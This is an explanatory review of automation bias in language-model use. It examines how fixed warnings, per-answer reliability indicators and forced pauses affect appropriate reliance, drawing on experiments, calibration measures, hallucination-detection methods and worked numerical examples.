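# Reliability indicators on each answer and forced pauses as remedies for over-trust in language models

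## Automation bias and what warnings and pauses are meant to change

Automation bias is the tendency to follow the output of an automated system and to discount information that contradicts it. The idea comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits and now applies to large language models, which produce fluent, confident text whether or not the content is right. People often accept a wrong answer from these models without checking it.

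Designers have proposed several interface changes to reduce over-trust. A fixed warning is the same notice on every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A reliability indicator marks a particular answer, or part of one, to show how likely it is to be correct or how well sources support it. A forced pause is a delay or required step that users cannot skip before seeing, accepting or sharing an answer. Cognitive forcing covers any design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion, for example by having them decide first. All of these add some friction, meaning effort or delay intended to change behaviour.

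A remedy for over-trust can help people tell good answers from bad, or it can make them trust every answer less. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is following the model's answer when it is wrong or no better than one's own, and underreliance is rejecting an answer that would have helped. A remedy that reduces overreliance but increases underreliance is not clearly an improvement.

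### Acting on wrong advice, and missing what nobody flagged

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied professional pilots in airline-style cockpits, described automation bias as the use of automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice from the system, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

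*Automation*, Skitka's report to the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment in which people overlooked events that an automated aid missed and followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which 100 events called for a button press. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges on the same screen were always right. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

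Removing the aid as a remedy would have done more harm than good, since students who had it gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for those without it. Students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, yet they still followed its mistakes. Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors of both kinds, but they were far from fully protected.

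The next body of evidence comes from clinical decision support, software that alerts doctors to possible mistakes. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous drug on the list. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, the students missed the danger in 78% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64%. They made these errors even though they had a reference book one click away and instructions to double-check against it.

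Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The review cautions that the system was simulated, so these numbers do not carry over directly to a hospital.

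Both kinds of error occur with language models. A student who copies an invented date into an essay makes a commission error. A tenant who asks a chatbot to list the risky clauses in a lease, then signs without noticing that the list leaves one out, makes an omission error. Warnings and reliability indicators mark text on the screen, so they are poorly suited to alerting the tenant to a missing clause. Researchers studying language models mostly plant false statements in answers, so their experiments provide far more evidence about commission errors than omission errors.

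In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list automation bias among the risks to human autonomy. They say people follow bad advice from machines because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. In one randomised experiment they cite, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. As possible remedies, Bengio and colleagues mention giving users accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly and deliberately. They also note that people hand work to AI because it is convenient, which complicates any such remedy. Evidence on long-term use is scarce, partly because outside researchers have little access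 to data on real conversations.

### From doubt to verification to reliance

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people deal with wrong answers from AI and distinguished three things that researchers often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need a check. Verification is checking the answer against at least one other source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

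A reader may doubt an answer because it contradicts itself or something they know. They may also have learned to check certain types of content, such as citations, numbers and medical guidance, even when nothing seems odd. But a language model's correct and invented answers can sound equally fluent and confident, so the text often gives a reader little help in telling them apart.

Someone who doubts an answer may not check it, because checking takes time, and someone who does check may miss the error. Lyell and colleagues note that in earlier studies some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the machine, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

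A warning can make many more people doubt an answer while helping only a few of them find the error. Suppose 100 people receive a wrong answer, 20 of them doubt it, a quarter of the doubters check it, and two in five checks find the error. Two people catch it. Now add a warning that triples the number of doubters to 60 and changes nothing else. Six people catch it. A researcher who measured doubt would report a large effect, yet 94 of the 100 people still don't know that the answer is wrong. The 54 doubters who didn't find the error must still decide whether to use the answer, and some will reject it. That is the right decision here, but they would reject a correct answer for the same reason.

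Different remedies plausibly act at different steps. A fixed warning can make users doubt an answer, but it doesn't make the answer easier to check. A link to a source makes checking easier. A forced pause gives users time to check but nothing to check against. Blanchard and colleagues mention an intervention that made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. This is what one would expect if the intervention raised doubt without leading people to check.

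Most research cannot show where a remedy fails because it records only reliance, the end of the process. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, but only six examine verification, two examine skepticism, and none examines all three.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people, recruited from two universities, as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers had set up the chatbot to give false information and defend it if challenged. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, where the chatbot offered a wrong ranking. They also summarised a 700-word scientific article, with 11 planted errors, and planned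 a trip to Copenhagen, for which the chatbot supplied 20 false details such as wrong admission prices. The researchers scored overreliance by how many errors remained in the finished work or, for the ranking, by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

Liu and colleagues then cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar ones, and looked for groups associated with high or low overreliance. People who overrelied pasted whole paragraphs without editing them and went back to the chatbot for each small decision. People who did not overrely read the task first and edited what they pasted.

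Nine people in the ranking task stopped for a long while on the task page, then went to the chatbot and typed, deleted and retyped a question. One of the questions was "But there is no air on the moon?", which is a good objection to taking matches there. All nine then adopted the chatbot's ranking. One participant explained afterwards that they had discussed their disagreement with it "and it convinced me". A search engine was available in the same window, but they consulted only the chatbot, the source they doubted. They had already worked out that they should be careful, so a warning to that effect would have given them no new information.

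The sample was small, and Liu and colleagues inferred hesitation from pauses, deletions and reports written after the task. The 15-minute limit discourages checking, and the chatbot was instructed to defend its mistakes, so it conceded errors less readily than many real chatbots do. The study shows that people can doubt an answer and still not check it elsewhere, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

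### The choices a designer has to make

"Warning" and "pause" cover a wide range of designs. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, collected 73 of them from 24 papers on chatbots, social media and other software. Most did one of three things: they demanded more from the user, restricted access to content, or changed the form of what the system displayed. For a measure against automation bias, the main choices are these:

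| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What the user sees | A general caution, a confidence level, links to sources, a counter-argument, a question, or only a delay |
| How much text it covers | The whole conversation, one answer, one sentence, or single words |
| When it comes | Before the answer appears, beside the answer, on accepting it, or before sharing it |
| Whether the user can skip it | Easy to ignore, dismissed with a click, or compulsory |
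| What triggers it | Every answer, low confidence, a sensitive topic, or the user's own behaviour |

People can comply with a compulsory step without doing the thinking it is meant to encourage. Chen and Gero built six designs and had 24 people use each of them for a short piece of writing. One design refused any prompt shorter than 20 words, in the hope that people would put more of their own thinking into it. One participant padded prompts with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the model had written earlier. The word minimum also slowed people down. Writing took 3.15 minutes on average with ordinary ChatGPT and more than twice as long with the minimum. All six designs took longer on average than writing without AI. Chen and Gero measured workload, memory and the sense of ownership over the text, but did not test whether anyone caught more errors.

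People learn to ignore a notice that appears even when nothing is wrong. Showing an indicator only on doubtful answers avoids this, but requires a way to identify them. Liu and colleagues suggest using the user's behaviour as the trigger instead. If someone pastes several long passages in a row, the interface could highlight the names and numbers in them; if someone keeps sending nearly the same question, it could suggest a search engine. They have not tested these ideas and concede that they have too little data to build a working detector. Rapid pasting can also be a sensible response to a deadline rather than a sign of over-trust.

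### Measuring whether people rely on the right answers

Counting how often people agree with a model overstates their reliance on it, because the count includes people who would have given the same answer alone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, survey the alternatives and note that most measures assume one piece of advice and one right answer. In a real conversation, a person may accept half of a reply, or accept the model's framing but reject its conclusion. Experiments usually avoid this problem by limiting the task to questions with a known answer.

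Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use a procedure with three steps. A participant answers a question alone, sees the model's advice and answers again. The researchers set aside the cases where the participant's answer already matched the advice, since those involve no decision about whom to believe. (Answering first is itself a mild form of cognitive forcing, and everyone in the experiment does it, including the comparison group.) They calculate three quantities from the remaining cases:

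- The **rate of following helpful advice** is the share of cases in which the participant took the advice, out of all cases in which taking it would have improved the answer. A low rate means underreliance.
- The **rate of resisting harmful advice** is the share of cases in which the participant did not take the advice, out of all cases in which taking it would have made the answer worse or no better. A low rate means overreliance.
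- The **appropriate reliance ratio** is the rate of following helpful advice divided by the rate of following harmful advice. The rate of following harmful advice is 1 minus the rate of resisting it.

A ratio of 1 means that the participant follows good and bad advice equally often, as they would by tossing a coin. The ratio rises above 1 when they follow good advice more often than bad, and if it is below 1, they would do better to reverse every decision.

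Suppose a user sees 50 good and 50 bad suggestions. A decision is correct if the user follows a good suggestion or resists a bad one. Without a warning, the user follows 35 good suggestions and 30 bad ones. With a warning, the user follows 30 good suggestions and 25 bad ones.

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of following helpful advice | 35/50 = 0.70 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| Rate of resisting harmful advice | 20/50 = 0.40 | 25/50 = 0.50 |
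| Appropriate reliance ratio | 0.70/0.60 = 1.17 | 0.60/0.50 = 1.20 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 35 + 20 = 55 | 30 + 25 = 55 |

The user makes as many correct decisions as before, because the warning removed five mistaken acceptances and added five mistaken rejections. Yet overreliance has fallen and the ratio has risen, and a report could truthfully present both as improvements. The ratio rose only because subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 makes it larger. In an extreme case, a user who follows only two good suggestions and one bad one has a ratio of 2.0 but makes just 51 correct decisions. A report therefore needs to give both rates alongside the ratio. Bo and colleagues reported all three and found that their interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

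The even split between good and bad suggestions also makes the warning look better than it should. Bo and colleagues chose that split to see how people react to each kind, but a useful model is right much more than half the time. If 90 suggestions are good and 10 are bad, and the user's rates stay as they are in the table, the user makes 63 + 4 = 67 correct decisions without the warning and 54 + 5 = 59 with it. The warning now prevents one mistaken acceptance but causes nine mistaken rejections, so it is worthwhile only where following a bad answer does more than nine times the harm of ignoring a good one.

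## How a reliability score for a single answer is produced

A reliability indicator needs a score for each answer, which software must compute without being told whether the answer is right. The score can come from the probabilities the model gives its own words, the confidence it states when asked, the agreement among repeated answers, or a check against outside sources. Only the last method compares the answer with anything outside a model. The others measure how strongly the model favours an answer, which helps only to the extent that strongly favoured answers tend to be true.

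### Word probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually one of the most likely. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used these probabilities to score the uncertainty of each word for a test interface that shades doubtful words. They averaged the log probabilities of the word's tokens, converted the average back into a probability and subtracted it from 1, so a word with a probability of 0.7 gets an uncertainty of 0.3. A program can score a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens, but long answers then score low just for being long. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

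A language model may give a word a low probability because it is uncertain which piece of information to give next or how to phrase it, and neither kind of uncertainty bears on whether the claim is true. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) separates both from uncertainty about the fact itself, which does bear on the claim's truth.

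Suppose a biography has reached the words "She graduated in", and the model gives "painting" a probability of 0.30, "art" 0.20, "acting" 0.10 and "1975" 0.40. If the model writes "painting", the word looks doubtful at 0.30. But "1975" would have been a different piece of information rather than a rival answer, and "art" means much the same as "painting" here. Fadeeva and colleagues use a second model to sort the alternatives by whether they agree with the chosen word, contradict it or concern something else. They then divide the probability of all the words that agree by the probability of all the words that agree or contradict:

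(0.30 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.83

In a generated biography of the singer Madonna, this method highlighted a wrong number of Grammy awards, while the plain probabilities highlighted a correct claim. The method doesn't help with misconceptions common in the training text, because a model can repeat them with high probability at every word.

Reasoning before the answer also distorts the probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had models think through multiple-choice questions in writing. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of "C" as the final answer mostly reflects that sentence. A practical obstacle is that some companies do not give outside developers the probabilities.

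### Stated confidence

A developer without access to the model's internal probabilities can ask the model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the rating is generated text and may not match those probabilities. It can also change with the wording of the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

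Stated confidence is also coarse. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61.1%. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities fell on such round numbers. Rounding matters for warnings because a designer can't pick out the most doubtful 3% of answers if a fifth of all answers share the lowest score.

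Stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities on the three models for which the researchers could compare the two.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model invents an answer, it may invent a different one the next time. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, uses this to detect errors. The software asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, putting two answers together if each one implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. Finally, it computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

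H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean the same, H is 0. If eight mean one thing and two another, H is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, which would raise the entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 if every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording. In one case, semantic entropy wrongly treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date.

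Longer texts take more computation to check. The software has to split a paragraph into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model each question three more times. A paragraph with ten claims needs at least 30 extra answers.

Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that semantic entropy does not suit errors that a model makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked models each question again 15 times and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is roughly the score of random guessing. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), in some datasets nearly half of the answers that a model repeats with the same meaning are wrong.

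A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. In a study by Tan and colleagues, a larger model from another company shared only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors. The researchers trained a small classifier to spot errors from the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer. Adding the internal activity of a second model as it read the answer raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879 in one test.

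### Checks against sources

A source check splits an answer into claims, searches for relevant documents and judges whether they support each claim. It can catch an error that the model makes consistently, if the search finds good evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims with and without summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best setup scored 0.90 out of 1 with the summaries and 0.27 without them. Web search alone fell short. However, a finished fact-check comes close to giving the model the answer, and few everyday questions have already been fact-checked.

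Source checks can also flag text that makes no factual claim. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested two existing detectors on conversations with a legal chatbot. The detectors caught about 97% and 98% of the errors, but only about three in ten of their flags marked real errors. Many false alarms were suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, such as that a doctor should have given the correct medicine. A new detector that filtered out such remarks still caught 94% of the errors, and 54% of its flags were correct.

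### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and two scoring methods rate them:

| | Method A | Method B |
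|---|---|---|
| Score on each right answer | 70% | 99% |
| Score on each wrong answer | 70% | 95% |
| Average score | 70% | 97.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Method A is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors. Method B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but a reader who sees "95%" on a wrong answer will think it is safe. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the reliability score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

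A warning that is either on or off depends on how well the scores rank answers. With method B, a designer could flag every answer that scores below 97% and catch all three errors without a false alarm. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration, which is reasonable if the interface displays a percentage. But calibration is easier to repair than ranking. Platt scaling, one of the methods that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) surveys, uses answers that people have already graded to fit a curve that converts raw scores into realistic probabilities. It could move B's scores close to 100% for correct answers and 0% for errors, but no curve can separate answers to which A gives the same score.

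Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report a real case that resembles method B. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Though badly inflated, the forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. However, nine successes are few, and a forecast made before an attempt is not the same as confidence in a finished answer.

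### How well calibrated current models are

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how confident they were across six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a given margin. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The confidence of reasoning models followed difficulty much more closely than that of chat models.

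Results for newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103 each, and one human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, came last with 0.367. A confidence label that works on a company's largest model may therefore mislead on a cheaper one. Part of the gap reflects accuracy rather than calibration, since the Brier score also improves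 when a model confidently gets more answers right.

Companies rarely publish calibration results for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They argue that the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot damages calibration, even when it improves accuracy. One reason is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training rewards a confident guess.

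Multiple-choice tests also leave out much of what people ask chatbots. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026 by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to ordinary use. Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded answers to 22 of the questions by hand, checking whether they were accurate, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent, and fair on civic topics such as voter ID. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent.

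The report is more useful for showing which scoring methods could catch which mistakes. It does not measure calibration, because these criteria do not compare stated probabilities with the rate of correct answers. Repeated sampling might reveal an answer that changes from Sunday to Monday. But an old figure or a missing regional exception could appear in every sample, and semantic entropy would then rate the answer as reliable. Catching that mistake would require checking the answer against a current source.

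### Warnings when errors are rare

To turn a score into a warning, a designer chooses a threshold and flags every answer on the wrong side of it. Suppose that this catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. How far a user should trust a flag then depends on how often the model is wrong. For 1,000 answers:

| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are right |
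|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 288 | 64 | 288 of 352 (82%) |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 160 of 240 (67%) |
| 3% | 24 | 97 | 24 of 121 (20%) |

The detector is equally good in every row. At a 3% error rate there are so many correct answers that a tenth of them far outnumber the errors, and four flags in five are false alarms. In general, if e is the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that the detector catches, and f the share of correct answers that it flags, then

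share of flags that are right = c × e / (c × e + f × (1 − e))

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) concludes that c and f carry over from a test to real use, but the share of flags that are right does not. A developer who tests a detector on a set where half the answers are wrong will see far fewer false alarms than users will.

Error rates also differ by subject, so the same detector can be useful on some questions and a nuisance on others. The 36% in the table is close to the error rate the company Forum AI found for four major chatbots on election questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In *HalluScan* (2026), small models were wrong on 2.5% of common-sense questions and on 93% of questions written to provoke wrong answers.

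On real material, where errors can be rare, most of a detector's flags may be false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested several detectors on 1,161 peer reviews of scientific papers, in which experts had found 20 invented statements. One detector caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so about 13 in 14 flags were false alarms. That may suit an editor who would otherwise check every review, but it would make a poor warning for a reader. *HALLMARK* (2026) examined tools that look for invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, about 24 in 25 flags from GPT-5.1 are false alarms.

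Some methods perform worse than the 80% and 10% in the example. A detector in *The Detectability Gap* (2026) caught between 66% and 88% of errors, depending on the dataset, with false alarms capped at 30%. It monitored an unusual type of model that refines a whole text in steps, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

More accurate models make the problem worse in a second way, because their remaining errors may be harder to detect. Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, which repeat across attempts.

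In an invented example, an older model makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers, of which 175 vary and 25 are self-consistent. A detector that relies on agreement catches 90% of the varying errors. It does no better than chance on the self-consistent ones, flagging 10% of them, the same rate as for correct answers. It therefore catches 160 errors, or 80%. A newer model makes the same 25 self-consistent errors but only five that vary. The same detector now catches about seven of the 30 errors and also flags 97 correct answers, so only about one flag in 15 is right. The models that Tan and colleagues tested are much weaker than today's best, but any method that relies on the model's own uncertainty could have the same problem.

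Stated confidence can also be too low on easy questions, as it was in the models that Michael and colleagues tested. If that pattern holds, a threshold that works on hard questions will flag too many correct answers on easy ones, where errors are rarest.

Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. For two in three flags to be right at a 3% error rate, a detector that catches 80% of errors could flag only about 1.2% of correct answers, instead of 10%. Some systems do better than that on a narrow task. In the peer-review test in *HalluPeer*, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 invented statements and flagged only 0.3% of the other reviews, or about three. About 85% of its flags would therefore be right, but the three invented statements it missed would carry no warning.

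## The same warning on every answer: experiments with disclaimers

A fixed warning is the easiest remedy for over-trust to add to a chatbot because it needs no reliability score. But the same warning appears on right and wrong answers, so it cannot show readers which ones to doubt. It can help people rely on answers appropriately only by getting them to examine the answers more closely.

### The notices on current chatbots

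ChatGPT and Gemini carry a general notice along the lines of "AI can make mistakes", according to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a November 2026 experiment by Zhou, Tu and colleagues. Companies have changed the wording over the years but kept the approach. In May 2023 ChatGPT's notice read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" (Willison, 2023, *ChatGPT should include inline tips*). The warning was on every page of the site, but a lawyer had just submitted court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and Willison called the warning clearly inadequate.

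By June 2024 ChatGPT's disclaimer had become "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The blog post *AI Disclaimers* (2024) recorded that Claude and Gemini displayed instructions to double-check responses. The newer notices add an instruction to check, but don't explain what to check or how.

Warnings inside answers have become rare, even on medical questions. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study in which about 1% of model outputs from 2025 included a warning that the model was not qualified to give medical guidance. The general notice may therefore be the only warning a user sees.

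Companies may also hope that a disclaimer reduces their legal liability, but Blanchard and colleagues think it offers limited protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Logic questions and jars of beans

Bo and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a fixed warning. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a paid-study website, and analysed data from 397. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many beans were in each of two glass jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jelly beans. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a small bonus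 for accurate answers at both stages.

The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice for every question and chose between them at random. On the jars, the advice came at five levels, from far too low to far too high. About 100 people saw each of these versions:

- Plain advice recommended an answer and explained it in two to four sentences.
- The fixed-warning version added a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and said that the model might not know the full context.
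- The marked-words version showed words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if it was below about 61%. Participants learned that the colours meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but not how the researchers had chosen the words.
- The implicit-answer version argued for an option on the logic questions without naming it. On the jars it left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out the recommended number themselves.

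The first three rows below give the results on the logic questions. The last two apply the measured rates to 100 pieces of advice, first split evenly between helpful and harmful, then from a model that is usually helpful.

| Logic questions | Plain advice | Fixed warning | Marked words | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of following helpful advice | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Rate of resisting harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
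| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Correct decisions, 50 helpful and 50 harmful | 55.0 | 63.5 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| Correct decisions, 90 helpful and 10 harmful | 63.8 | 69.5 | 53.0 | 58.5 |

Only the fixed warning significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio (p = .04; a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time if the warning had no effect). Marked words and implicit answers helped people resist harmful advice (p = .01 and p = .002), but people also followed less of the helpful advice, though those declines were small enough to be due to chance. If the declines are real, people using a model that is right nine times out of ten would do worse with either design than with plain advice.

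The evidence for the fixed warning is weaker than it looks in the table. Its effects on the two separate rates were not significant (p = .2 and .05). Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with plain advice 12 times, testing each of the three designs once on the logic questions and at three cut-offs on the jars. Only one comparison, for the fixed warning, gave a p-value below .05. They followed an analysis plan that did not correct for multiple tests. A standard correction for the three logic comparisons alone would require a p-value below .017.

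Accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the versions either. Across all versions, people chose the right option 36.0% of the time on their own and 46.1% after seeing the model's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had followed the model whenever only it was right and kept their own answer whenever only they were right.

On the jars, people could follow the advice part of the way. Someone who first guessed 400, saw advice of 600 and settled on 500 had moved half the distance, a "weight of advice" of 0.5. Counting anyone who moved more than half the distance as following the advice gives these rates:

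| Bean estimates | Plain advice | Fixed warning | Marked words | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of following helpful advice | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Rate of resisting harmful advice | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

No version significantly improved the ratio, whether the researchers used this cut-off, counted any movement at all, or counted only a nearly complete switch. With the strictest cut-off, the fixed warning raised the rate of resisting harmful advice from 0.68 to 0.79 (p = .02), but the rate of following helpful advice fell from 0.47 to 0.39. The fall could be due to chance, but the two changes together look more like general wariness than better judgement. People who had to finish the calculation themselves often ignored the advice altogether. Accuracy again did not differ between versions, and the average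 error was about the same after the advice (47.0%) as before it (45.7%).

The results may differ because participants could check a logical argument but not a bean count. The warning told them to verify the advice, yet the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. A careful second reading could still expose a bad argument, because everything needed to judge it was on the page. Looking again at the photograph would reveal much less, because many of the beans were hidden.

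### Confidence and time

A remedy might also help by making people less sure of their mistakes. Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one (p = .02 across all versions). When each version was tested separately, this pattern was significant only for marked words.

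The fixed warning did better on the logic questions, where people who saw it and followed the advice gained less confidence from bad advice than from good (p = .04). No other version had this effect, and the warning did not have it in the jar task. Marked words also lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was.

The warning added little time. People took significantly longer with marked words than with plain advice, and implicit answers nearly doubled the time they spent on the jar advice relative to their first estimate. The extra time did not significantly improve the ratio on either task.

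### The standard ChatGPT warning in a medical trial

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, each with two possible diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis per case. The student then read a reply, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other diagnosis and could switch. One group also saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

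Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. This is plausible, because the students' average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice-taking. People in the logic experiment, by contrast, followed 56% of harmful advice when they saw no warning.

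The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. "Fail" in the paper's title therefore overstates the result.

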